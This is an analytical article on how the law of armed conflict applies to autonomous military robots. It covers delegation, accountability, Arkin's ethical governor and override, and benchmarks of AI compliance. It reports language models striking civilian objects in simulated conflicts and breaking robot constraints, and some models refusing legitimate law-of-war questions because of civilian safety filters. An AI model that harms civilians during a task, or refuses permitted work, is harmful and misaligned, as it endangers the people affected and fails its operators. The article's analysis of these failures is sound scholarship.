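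The third case is an unarmed robot carrying a wounded soldier. The robot attacks nobody, so the part of Article 57 relevant to its journey is the duty of constant care in military operations. The official commentary defines military operations as movements and other activities "with a view to combat." An evacuation fits that definition less well than an ammunition run does, but Jensen applies the duty to non-combat vehicles generally. He quotes Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that forces must design and rely on such vehicles with the safety of civilians in mind. A ground vehicle should avoid injuring civilians or damaging their buildings, and an aircraft should not crash into civilian objects when it loses its link. Within those limits, a commander can let the robot choose its route and speed and decide when to stop and wait.

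The choice of whom to collect first needs tighter limits. Article 10 of Protocol I forbids distinctions in the care of the wounded on any but medical grounds. A commander could hardly defend using a robot programmed to pass by a badly wounded enemy to collect a lightly wounded friendly soldier.

Refusal is also riskier here than for an armed robot, because Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention requires the parties to a conflict to take all possible measures, without delay, to search for and collect the wounded. Wood notes that the standard is what a reasonable commander would do in the circumstances, so a commander does not have to send a robot to certain destruction. But if a robot turned back at the first sound of gunfire, or left a casualty behind to resume an ammunition run, the force that allowed this could be in breach.

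A robot that changes jobs on its own initiative may also lack legal protection. Protocol I protects a vehicle as a medical transport only while a competent authority has assigned it exclusively to medical work. If a supply robot picks up a casualty while still carrying ammunition, the enemy may lawfully attack the robot but may not target the wounded soldier. A competent authority could assign the empty robot to medical work for the return trip, but the robot could not make that assignment itself.

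### The argument that only people can apply these rules

In these cases the robot mostly fills in details that a commander has left open. Many critics think even this goes too far when the detail is which person to kill. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes LOAC, holds that the rules require "context-specific judgements" from those who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Set out premise by premise, the argument runs roughly as follows:

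1. Distinction, proportionality and precautions require judgments that depend on the context of the attack.
2. LOAC requires people to make those judgments.
3. Machines cannot make them.
4. When a machine selects a target, no person makes the judgment for that target.
5. An attack is unlawful if nobody has made the required judgment.
6. A commander therefore may not let a machine select targets.

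The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian gives a reason to doubt that machines can make these judgments. Software learns from precisely labeled examples, but the law's terms are vague, perhaps deliberately, so few such examples exist. This is a serious problem for judging proportionality and a smaller one for recognizing tanks. People fail at such judgments too. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, because they believed it was descending to attack them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

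Jensen and Wood both reject the conclusion, but their reasons are hard to reconcile. Jensen denies that LOAC requires a person to make the judgment. On this view, Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't specify who or what must perform it, so a machine may do so once it can do it adequately. Jensen cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that there is "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system." Jensen also shows that states disagreed at the UN talks that year, with Greece and Germany supporting a legal requirement of some human control. That disagreement is good evidence against a settled ban, but it doesn't establish what the treaty's words mean.

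Wood agrees that the duties fall on people, but says that a person still makes the judgment when a machine selects the target. Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence, and Wood argues that only agents can act, while a weapon merely executes a process that somebody started. Nobody expects a rifle or a bomb to tell soldiers from civilians. The person who launches the weapon makes that judgment, which has to cover everything the weapon is likely to do.

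The treaty's text supports Wood's reading of the duties that come before an attack, because it addresses them to "those who plan or decide." On this reading, the judgment always belongs to a person, so a commander can never hand it over and can only make it earlier, for a wider range of possible outcomes. The robot's freedom then extends only as far as the commander can foresee what it will do.

Armed forces already have some people make the judgments LOAC requires and others release the weapon. The researcher Merel Ekelhof, whom Jensen discusses, describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a target hidden by bad weather. A targeting team that included a lawyer approved the target, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the bomb guides itself. The pilot gathers no intelligence about the target and does no legal analysis. If LOAC required the person who releases the weapon to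 make every judgment, much ordinary bombing and artillery fire would be unlawful.

Wood tests the position on an imaginary enemy command center in a city, with five to ten civilians among its staff. Wood assumes that destroying it would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside and pose a small risk to workers in the office building next door. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognizes combat dress with high reliability and weapons with medium reliability. It would kill all the soldiers. It would probably also kill three to five civilians, because it would mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols.

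A critic can object that the drone picks out civilians and shoots them, whereas the bomb kills them only because they are near a military target. Wood replies that the attacker is aiming at the command center in both cases, that a bomb cannot tell people apart, and that choosing the bomb would be illegal because the attacker must minimize civilian harm. This reply is persuasive about the choice between the two weapons, but less so about the drone's settings. The soldiers in the example all wear combat dress, so the drone could find them without looking for weapons, and its weapon detector is what endangers the cleaners and secretaries. If the attacker can switch the detector off, the duty to take all feasible precautions seems to require doing so.

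The reply also needs a definite objective. Article 51 prohibits attacks not directed at a specific military objective, as well as bombardment that treats several separate objectives in a town as one. A particular command center is specific enough. An order to attack any fighters found in the city this week looks like many attacks, and the commander can hardly have judged each one in advance. Wood concedes that a weapon without limits of time and area could put large areas at grave risk.

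### Holding back when the law permits force

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can follow LOAC as well as people or better, but still object to them.

Shany and Shereshevsky note that the law of armed conflict permits attacks on lawful targets without requiring them, so soldiers can choose to spare an enemy. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, did not shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier running along a trench, partly because the man was holding up his trousers, though the law allowed Orwell to fire. A machine does not reconsider an attack once it has identified a lawful target, so Shany and Shereshevsky expect autonomous weapons to use as much force as the law allows. They believe this damages human dignity on both sides, because it removes the attacker's choice to hold back and the target's hope of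 being spared.

The argument depends more on human choice than on compassion, so it is less vulnerable to the usual objection that soldiers also act from fear and hatred. To preserve that choice, Shany and Shereshevsky want the law to require *meaningful human control*, a phrase that many states and campaigners use in different senses. They use it to mean that a person can intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement.

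Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that other considerations could outweigh the argument if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced suffering. The argument would also be weaker if engineers built weapons that sometimes held back as people do, though Shany and Shereshevsky see little sign that states plan to build them.

The argument that replacing soldiers with robots removes the chance of mercy is strongest for weapons that replace a soldier who would have seen the target. A gunner who fires at map coordinates doesn't see the people there, so replacing the gunner loses much less. The argument hardly applies to guns that shoot down missiles. A commander can also show mercy in advance, for example through rules of engagement that forbid firing on unarmed soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that programmed mercy would still be part of a script. That is true, but it would spare the enemy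 soldier's life just as a human's mercy would.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that existing LOAC does not clearly prohibit autonomous weapons. One could appeal to the Martens clause, a century-old treaty provision that refers to "the laws of humanity" where specific rules are missing, but they warn that this could backfire, because military lawyers could stretch the principle of military necessity in the same way to justify more harm. They would prefer new treaty rules, but failing those, they turn to human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless they have established that the use respects the right to life. Since LOAC does not address this aspect of dignity, they argue, human rights law may fill the gap, though they admit that states may not accept this. Their case gives a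 commander a serious moral reason, but not yet a legal duty, to keep a person able to call off attacks on people.

### Soldiers as autonomous weapons

Commanders already leave life-and-death judgments to subordinates they cannot see. Corn therefore describes soldiers as autonomous weapon systems. No amount of training guarantees that a soldier will obey the law, yet nobody doubts that sending soldiers into battle is lawful. Corn thinks this is because armies have good reason to be confident that their soldiers will obey it. Basic training instills discipline, unit commanders continue the training and set an example, and the threat of punishment gives everyone a reason to take the law seriously. Corn would ask for comparable confidence in a machine, and opposes banning machines that meet that standard.

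A commander's confidence in an autonomous weapon can come from the setting as well as from the machine. Corn compares the anti-personnel landmine with the Phalanx gun that defends ships, neither of which can tell a soldier from a civilian. Most states have banned the mine, since anybody may step on it, but the Phalanx causes little concern because almost nothing except an attacking missile flies low and fast toward a warship.

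The comparison with soldiers fails because a field commander can train, correct and inspire a soldier, but Corn expects commanders to have almost no influence on how an autonomous weapon reasons. The weapon resembles a replacement who arrives straight from basic training and goes into combat the same day, except that even this soldier, unlike the weapon, would start to pick up the unit's habits and respond to its leaders.

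Corn concludes that the most important steps must come before the weapon reaches the field. The armed forces must define its task precisely, set national standards of legal compliance, and have lawyers who understand the technology review the weapon. Corn also calls for more confidence in the weapon than in a new soldier, because the commander can do little to correct it later and because experts should be able to find and remove software faults more reliably than anyone can detect a hidden flaw in a person.

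The second reason now looks optimistic. Five years later, Miller wrote that it was difficult, if not impossible, to work out why an AI system had acted as it did. Testing justifies confidence better than inspection does, because engineers can run a robot through the same scene a thousand times with small changes, which nobody can do with a soldier. But a fault that testing misses will be in every copy of the software, whereas other soldiers usually don't share one soldier's bad judgment. Punishment also does not deter a robot. However, Corn may underrate the field commander, who cannot change the robot's reasoning but can still decide where, when and against what to use it.

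### Who answers for a robot's initiative

A commander who deliberately uses a robot to kill civilians is guilty of a war crime, as they would be with any other weapon. The case is harder when a robot kills civilians through a choice that nobody ordered or wanted.

Lawyers usually turn first to *command responsibility*, which makes commanders criminally liable for crimes their forces commit. In Miller's summary of the test, a commander is liable if she knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, includes the words "should have known" for military commanders. Article 86 of Protocol I is a little narrower because it refers to superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was committing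 or about to commit a breach. Responsibility can reach every level of command, including senior civilians.

The doctrine of command responsibility does not fit robots neatly, because it assumes that a subordinate committed a crime. A robot has no criminal intent and commits no crime, so strictly speaking the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Most war crimes also require intent or knowledge, so a commander who was only careless may not be directly guilty of one either. Critics call the result a responsibility gap.

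Jensen denies that there is a gap, because Article 57 covers everyone who plans or decides on an attack, and others have duties when they develop, review and approve the weapon. Although many people have these duties, a prosecutor still has to prove that a particular person committed a crime. Corn would extend the "should have known" standard to the officials who approve a weapon for use, if their process was objectively too weak to ensure that the weapon complied with the law. Corn admits that current doctrine cannot support this, since procurement officials rarely command anyone.

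Other forms of accountability do not require proof of criminal intent. Jensen reports a proposal by the legal scholar Laura Dickinson to rely more on administrative measures, such as inquiries, disciplinary sanctions and reforms. Under Article 91 of Protocol I, a state is also responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation. The gap is therefore mainly in criminal punishment for carelessness, though that is still a loss to victims who want someone convicted.

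Miller thinks critics underestimate command responsibility, and bases a definition of meaningful human control on it. Under this definition, the commander must be able to understand what the weapon can and cannot do and explain this to her forces, limit at least the time and area in which it operates, and investigate when it does something unexpected. Unlike Shany and Shereshevsky, Miller does not always require that a person be able to intervene during an attack.

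A commander's understanding of a robot's limits affects what she can foresee. Suppose tests show that an anti-tank robot sometimes mistakes combine harvesters for tanks. A commander who has read the results and uses the robot in empty desert has acted reasonably. If she sends it through farmland at harvest time, her knowledge counts heavily against her. Leaving the results unread would do little to excuse her. Miller stresses that commanders must seek out reasonably available information and may not rely on assurances they should have known were unreliable. If headquarters gave her a false error rate that she had no reason to doubt, the blame may fall instead on the superior commander who failed to prepare her properly.

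Miller compares a robot's first unforeseeable error with a satellite-guided bomb that goes astray because of a guidance fault. The commander probably broke no rule by relying on a weapon that had tested well, but she must now report the incident, have it investigated and act on the findings. If she changes nothing and the error recurs, she can no longer call it unforeseeable. Michael Meier, a senior US Army adviser on the law of war, told Miller that everything depends on "whether the commander's confidence in the system is reasonable."

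Miller maintains that a robot's mistake can be unforeseeable only once. That holds for a fault that repeats, such as the harvesters' fault. A robot that runs on learned software might make a different mistake each time, and its commander could honestly say that she had not expected any of them. After the third or fourth, though, she would know that the robot was unpredictable, and this would limit where she could reasonably send it. Miller reaches a similar result for accidents that investigators cannot explain. The commander would probably have to restrict the robot sharply or stop using it.

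## How legal and ethical rules are programmed into a robot

A commander can restrict a robot only in ways that its software can apply. Engineers write these restrictions as *coded constraints*, legal or ethical rules in the software that forbid an action, require it or attach conditions to it. The best-documented design of this kind is the *ethical governor*, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin developed at Georgia Tech between 2006 and 2009 with US Army funding. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" that might let robots act more humanely than people do under great stress.

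Arkin's governor is named after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe bounds. It sits between the software that picks the robot's next action and the hardware that performs it. It checks only lethal actions, so it would not stop a supply robot from driving through a farmyard.

### The test a lethal response must pass

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2012) sets out the design formally. *P* is the set of all responses the robot could make, from flying on to firing a missile. One subset contains the lethal responses that would violate a constraint. If the control software proposes a response ρ from this subset, the governor replaces it with the null response ø, which here means holding fire, or with an acceptable alternative. It also reports the violated constraint to the planning software and the operator, who can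 then change the plan.

Each constraint is a short record that contains the rule's type (prohibition or obligation), its source, whether it is active on this mission, a plain-English description, and the logical condition that triggers it. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property has the condition "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark."

Prohibitions come from both the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. The software stores the legal rules in long-term memory and the rules specific to the mission in short-term memory.

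The governor permits an attack only if it passes these checks in order:

1. Someone has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for the attack.
2. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty. If it hasn't, it may maneuver for a better look.
3. Every active prohibition is false. A single true one blocks the attack.
4. At least one active obligation is true, meaning that the orders require an attack on this kind of target.
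5. Some combination of weapon, aim and release position would probably destroy the target while keeping civilian harm acceptable for a target of that importance. The governor searches for the combination that does this best.

The fourth check is unusual because Arkin wanted more than the permission that LOAC gives. In an interview with the Fondazione Bassetti, he said he started by assuming that an armed robot may never fire on its own, then added exceptions for situations it can clearly recognize. A robot built this way cannot start an attack that nobody foresaw, which removes the most dangerous kind of initiative. But it also has no discretion to spare a target that passes every check, and Shany and Shereshevsky object to this.

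Arkin's team tested the governor in a simulation modeled on a 2006 event in which American forces declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated drone identified the fighters, and its control software proposed to fire because the team had set it to attack any identified enemy. The governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery, which the team had classed as a cultural landmark. This rule is broader than LOAC, which forbids attacks directed at protected cultural property but gives no blanket protection to soldiers near it. Whoever coded the rule made a legal choice that the robot would apply at every cemetery.

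### One engagement with invented numbers

For the last check, the prototype used a table with five levels of military necessity. Level 1 allowed no collateral damage, level 2 allowed low damage, levels 3 and 4 allowed medium damage, and level 5 allowed high damage. These values were placeholders, but the top level shows a danger in the method, because anyone who enters a 5 removes the limit on civilian harm. LOAC has no level of military necessity that removes this limit.

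Suppose a drone with this governor finds three trucks on a road. All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

The operator has accepted responsibility for the mission. The drone's software identifies the trucks as the enemy's with 93% confidence, above the commander's threshold of 90%. The trucks are inside the zone that the commander drew on the map and 300 meters from a clinic. The force's lawyers have approved a rule against attacking anything within 200 meters of a medical facility, so no prohibition applies to the target itself. The mission's rules oblige the drone to attack enemy convoys in the zone. The commander has rated the military necessity at level 2, and the designers have defined "low" damage as at most 0.5 expected civilian casualties.

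The governor then compares the ways of attacking:

| Option | Chance of destroying the trucks | Expected civilian casualties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, released from the north | 90% | 3.0 | Forbidden: blast would reach the clinic |
| Bomb, released from the south | 90% | 1.2 | Too much harm for level 2 |
| Missile | 60% | 0.3 | Acceptable |
| Gun | 10% | 0.1 | Acceptable, but less effective |

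It starts with the most effective weapon, rejects both bomb releases, moves down to the missile and fires.

If the commander had rated the necessity at level 3, with a limit of 2 expected casualties, the governor would have dropped the bomb from the south. The expected civilian casualties would have been four times as high, although nothing on the road had changed. If the commander had instead set the identification threshold at 95%, the drone would not have fired.

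The drone measured distances, estimated its own certainty and predicted casualties with a model people had built. People also set the threshold, the zone, the 200-meter distance and the necessity rating, defined "low," and gave the order to attack convoys. The commander and the designers weighed civilian harm against military advantage when the commander chose level 2 and the designers chose 0.5. This fits Wood's view that people who use such weapons make the legal judgment in advance. But the rating stays at 2 until somebody changes it, even if the trucks have already delivered their ammunition and are returning empty.

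### The adviser and the override

Because so much depends on what people enter beforehand, Arkin's design includes a *responsibility adviser*, a program that tells the operator what they are authorizing. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a partly finished version. The operator logs in with a name, military ID number and date of last training, which the program verifies. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has already approved. The program then presents the obligations to use force one at a time, in plain English and with related cases from the news, and the operator must accept each one. Next, it shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

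The published test of the adviser was very limited. One of the experimenters played an inexperienced user on two missions, and the program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. This shows that the software retrieved the correct text, but it provides no evidence that a tired operator would read or understand it. Arkin and his co-authors left the effect on operators' decisions to later experiments.

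During the mission, the operator can override the governor in either direction:

| Governor | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No override | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Override | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | No override | Can fire |
| Permission to fire | Override | Cannot fire |

An operator acting alone can override the robot to stop an attack immediately, as with an emergency stop. To override it to permit a forbidden attack, two people must each enter a code, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The program first lists every constraint the attack would violate, and the operator must acknowledge each one. It then records the override and sends a report to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped the report to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

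The table is an "exclusive or," and this design has a flaw. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator cancels it. A bus then drives into the danger area, and the governor withdraws its permission. If the operator's override is still set, the result changes from "cannot fire" to "can fire" without anyone entering a code. It would be safer to make the operator's stop a separate command that always takes priority.

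Arkin and colleagues justify the override by citing the philosopher Michael Walzer, who argues that leaders may break the laws of war in the face of an "imminent catastrophe." LOAC contains no such general exception, so a commander who used the override for this reason would be ordering a war crime. The override is easier to defend when a coded rule is stricter than the law, as with the cemetery. Arkin and colleagues concede that it may be wiser to leave this override out, so that the system can err only by not firing.

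Another component, the *ethical adaptor*, takes initiative away from the robot after mistakes. It keeps a running score that its designers call "guilt," without suggesting that the robot feels anything. The score rises when operators criticize the robot or when an attack does more harm than the robot predicted. Each class of weapon shuts off when the score reaches a set threshold, which is lowest for the most destructive weapons. At the maximum score, the robot cannot use any weapons until people have reviewed its actions, but it can still do reconnaissance.

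The formula is guilt = *a* × (β − θ), where β is a weighted sum of the harm, θ is a threshold set for each robot, and *a* is a scaling factor that is smaller for more important missions. In one simulated attack, a drone dropped a bomb after predicting no civilian harm, but two civilians died and a building was badly damaged. The two deaths added 2 × 1 to β, the underestimate of casualties added 50, and the unexpected damage to the building added 25. With *a* at 0.75 and θ at zero, the guilt score would rise by about 58 points out of a maximum of 100. Arkin and colleagues stress that the weights are arbitrary. Still, these weights count the damaged building far more than the two deaths themselves, and anyone who replaced them would have to justify the new ones.

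### Rules, learning and language models

The governor is a *top-down* system, in which people write the rules and software applies them. In 2008 Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney compared this approach with two others in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office. In a *bottom-up* system, the machine learns how to behave from examples or experience. A *hybrid* system combines rules with learning, and Lin and his colleagues considered it the most promising of the three.

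Top-down rules are easy to inspect. When the governor blocks an attack, the operator can see which rule blocked it. But written rules cover only the situations their writers foresaw, so a robot that must hold back whenever no rule applies will have little initiative in unfamiliar ones.

A learned system can respond to scenes that nobody described to it, which in principle lets it use more initiative. But the commander can't read what it has learned, so its behavior is harder to foresee. If commanders may lawfully delegate only what they can foresee, the more adaptable robot may have less freedom in practice. Arkin's team kept machine learning out of the ethical components for a similar reason. They allowed changes only to the explicit list of constraints and only between missions, and they required that the operator be told about each change.

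Arkin surveyed related designs by other groups in a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The US Naval Postgraduate School tested constraints that kept an underwater search vehicle out of forbidden areas while it completed its mission, so the technique also works for unarmed robots. Researchers in Bristol added a layer that predicts the consequences of a small robot's possible actions and suggests better ones. An eldercare robot chose actions using principles drawn from ethicists' judgments, which is closer to a hybrid design. Arkin thought the use of such technology in battle was probably still "a decade or two away."

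Language models have since made the distinction between rules and learning less clear. A commander can give one a rule in ordinary English, and the model already has some grasp of words such as "excessive" from its training. Nobody has to translate the rule into logic. Arkin's team was worried enough about that step to want the translator to bear responsibility for it. But the rule then works only through the model's learned behavior, so there is no logical condition to inspect, and the model may not follow the rule.

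Google DeepMind tested how well models follow instructions about a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every leading model tested broke at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's limits, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, so newer ones may do better. An error rate anywhere near that would still be a strong reason to add a governor, a short list of fixed rules that blocks any forbidden action the language model proposes. The robot could then improvise within the rules, but it could not take actions that the rules forbade by mistake.

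### Attempts to measure compliance

Google's test is called ASIMOV-2.0. A separate program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is also called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). It is meant to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA (2024) stresses that the program does not build weapons or design algorithms for them. The things DARPA lists to measure include adherence to the commander's intent and to ethical norms.

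DARPA announced seven contractors in December 2024: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales. CoVar's contract is worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). Saab leads its team with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Arizona State University is working with the University of New South Wales. The program manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

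As of January 2026, DARPA's page for the program listed no results. The closest thing to a published result is *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, May 2026), which describes a benchmark and its first test. The work is probably connected to ASIMOV, because DARPA funded it and several of the researchers are from Kitware, but the paper does not mention the program.

REBAR breaks down the Defense Department's five principles for AI, such as "reliable" and "governable," into 135 items that a simulator can record. One example is whether a drone detects a vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. Each item has a difficulty from 0 to 100, based on conditions such as rain, fog and altitude. A robot that passes gets credit only for the easiest of these conditions, so if the rain rates 20 and the altitude 50, it scores 20. REBAR also reports "confidence," the share of items the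 robot passed.

In the first test, a simulated drone searched for military targets such as a mobile radar in 215 setups. It was good at recognizing enemies and civilians and usually accomplished its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy conditions, and Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should use it where civilians are likely to be present. The conditions they list for marking a target concern only the drone's confidence in its detections. The drone therefore seems to have lacked a rule about bystanders rather than the ability to detect them, and a coded constraint could supply that rule.

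The finding is useful, but the scores need careful interpretation. REBAR's difficulty ratings mostly reflect how hard it is to see rather than how hard it is to choose rightly. Failing a test can also raise a robot's score, because the calculation leaves out failures. In the paper's example, a robot passes tests of difficulty 30, 50 and 80 on its first run and scores 30, the lowest of the three. On the second run it fails the easiest test and scores 50. Its average is 40, higher than the 30 it would have averaged by passing everything twice. The confidence figure falls to 83%, but a commander who looked only at the score could be misled.

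*ARMOR 2025* tests models' knowledge of the rules, not their behavior. Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions with the help of language models, checked them by hand, and gave them to 21 models. The questions come from the US law of war manual, Marine Corps training material on rules of engagement, and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The published scores cover 20 of the models and range from 81.1% to 95.4%; the table shows a selection.

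| Model | Average score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 95.4% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.3% | 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 88.7% | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 82.4% | 9 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 0 |

The models did better at spotting facts in a scenario than at weighing competing values. Refusals were rare, but some seemed to come from civilian safety filters that reacted to words such as "engage." A robot that refused an order for this reason would lose useful initiative without protecting anyone. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small enough to run on equipment in the field, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

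A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. One sample question is about the limits on an attack that would probably cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can get this right without being able to judge whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Another question, on an ethics official's duty to answer queries about an officer's financial disclosures, has nothing to do with combat. Johns and colleagues warn that a strong result does not show readiness for autonomous use.

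Models can also state a rule correctly and still break it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) had language models choose targets over several turns of a simulated conflict. Every model attacked some civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation, and LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as the crisis went on. The study simulated command decisions and did not test robots, but its results are closer to what a commander needs to know than quiz scores are.

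### Terms without fixed values

The main objection to coding the law is that its most important terms have no fixed values. Software needs some test for when harm is "excessive" or a precaution "feasible," but the law leaves both to be judged case by case. Arkin acknowledges most of this in his 2017 chapter for UNODA. He lists these known difficulties: ethical rules are abstract, their conditions are imprecise and depend on context, and they often conflict.

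Arkin replies that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire whenever its target is uncertain. This is a good answer to uncertainty about facts, but it requires software that can detect when its identification may be wrong. If the software mistakes a combine harvester for a tank and assigns 97% confidence to that identification, the robot will fire if the confidence required to fire is any lower than 97%.

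A robot that is cautious about facts still has no standard for what counts as "excessive." The drone in the illustration could be certain that an attack would kill one civilian and have no basis for deciding whether one was too many. Its designers could avoid the problem by forbidding any attack with expected civilian harm. The robot would then be safer than the law requires, but it would have to let many lawful targets go, and an enemy who discovered the rule could protect vehicles by parking them beside houses.

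Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose a different way to divide planning between people and computers. A person approves the ways of measuring harm, and a computer simulates a large number of possible actions. During the simulations, the computer itself sets the weight of each ethical factor, based on how much the factor varies. The commander then chooses among the few best actions and applies the principles that nobody can measure satisfactorily.

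The method's weak point is how it weights factors. Akay and his co-authors reason that casualties should count for less if they are high in every scenario, because they then help less in choosing between actions. That makes sense for sorting options, but the commander also has to decide whether any option is acceptable, and uniformly high casualties matter enormously to that decision. One of the formulas also seems to work against its stated purpose, which is to give less weight to a factor that varies equally under every action. Suppose there are two actions, and the risk to troops varies equally under both, while 90% of the variation in civilian harm occurs under one. The formula gives the risk to troops 68% of the weight and civilian harm only 32%.

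"Feasible" raises a similar problem, because a robot can nearly always look again. Each extra pass over the trucks might raise its certainty, but it also uses fuel and gives the trucks time to leave. If the number of passes is fixed in advance, the robot can't adapt it to the situation. But if the robot chooses the number, it is judging what is feasible, and the commander needs some reason to trust that judgment.

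The null response, in which a robot stops when it is unsure, suits a weapon better than a robot carrying a wounded soldier, who may bleed to death in the open if the robot stops. The designers of such a robot need a different default for each function, such as returning to the last place of cover or calling the operator. They also need some constraints that require the robot to keep going, which will sometimes conflict with those that require it to stop.

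## How a commander sets the limits of a robot's initiative in an order

The designers of an evacuation robot cannot settle every conflict between stopping and continuing, because the right choice depends on the mission. The commander has to settle some of them in the order that sends the robot out. Armies already know how to write orders for subordinates who may be out of contact when the plan fails, and some researchers want commanders to give robots the same kind of order.

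### Mission command

Under *mission command*, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. The U.S. Army's 2012 manual *ADP 6-0* describes it as using mission orders to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent.

The *commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. *Mission orders* specify the result but not the steps. Under Australian doctrine, subordinates have a duty to use *disciplined initiative*, which means acting independently within that intent, so a subordinate who watches a plan fail while waiting for instructions may be at fault. *Risk acceptance* means the commander decides how much danger the mission is worth, so that subordinates know how bold to be.

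For the supply run, the patrol leader might tell a corporal, "Get the ammunition and water to the forward position by dark so that it can hold overnight, and don't draw fire onto the farm." If a crater blocks the track, the corporal can go around it without asking, but knows to avoid the farmyard.

Mission command grew out of Prussian practice about 150 years ago, under the name *Auftragstaktik*. The historian David Stahel, whose work the Australian Army Research Centre discusses, says it never had a golden age. German commanders applied it differently, and some not at all. The argument for it is that war upsets detailed plans. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

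An army can give some subordinates more latitude than others. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) describes command as a spectrum, which the force presents as a move away from using mission command as its only model. A commander could likewise give one robot a goal to reach and another a fixed track to follow.

### Which principles a robot can meet

In 2020 the security scholar Robert Bunker assessed whether armed robots could meet the seven principles of mission command in US Army doctrine. His publisher, the Association of the United States Army, quotes him as writing that military theorists never imagined armed robots, so the doctrine is only about people. In April 2026, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues reassessed six of the principles in *Meaningful Human Command* and changed four of his answers.

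| Principle | Bunker: can a machine meet it? | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Viher (2020), who reviewed Bunker's paper for a Croatian journal, explains that Bunker thinks software can supply competence and risk acceptance because algorithms can handle both and neither depends on emotion. This reasoning is convincing for competence but not for risk acceptance, because calculating a risk is not the same as accepting it. A robot can estimate its chance of being seen on a route, but the commander decides whether to take that risk with a wounded soldier on board.

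Bunker rules out mutual trust between a commander and a robot because trust is an emotion that people build through shared experience. Hepworth and colleagues agree that a robot cannot trust its commander, but they think the commander can have enough confidence in the robot to delegate. The robot's inability to trust matters little, because it does not need reassurance before it takes a risk. The limits on the commander's trust matter more, because a commander can count on most soldiers not wanting to let their comrades down but has to rely on test results for a robot.

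Bunker thought a machine could share a logical understanding of a mission but not a moral one. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a working model of the mission, including its goals and limits, is enough. But they also write that researchers have measured only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has defined the machine's side of a shared understanding. Their answer is therefore still a goal for engineers rather than a research finding.

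On intent, orders and initiative, Bunker argued that machines can manage well-defined problems but fall behind people as the situation gets more complicated. Hepworth and colleagues reply that intent gives the robot its objectives and constraints, that orders without a prescribed method suit software that searches for its own solution, and that a robot can combine simple actions to solve a problem nobody programmed it for. Progress in AI since 2020 supports their position on orders in ordinary language, but it supports their position on discipline less, since language models that can state a rule still sometimes break it.

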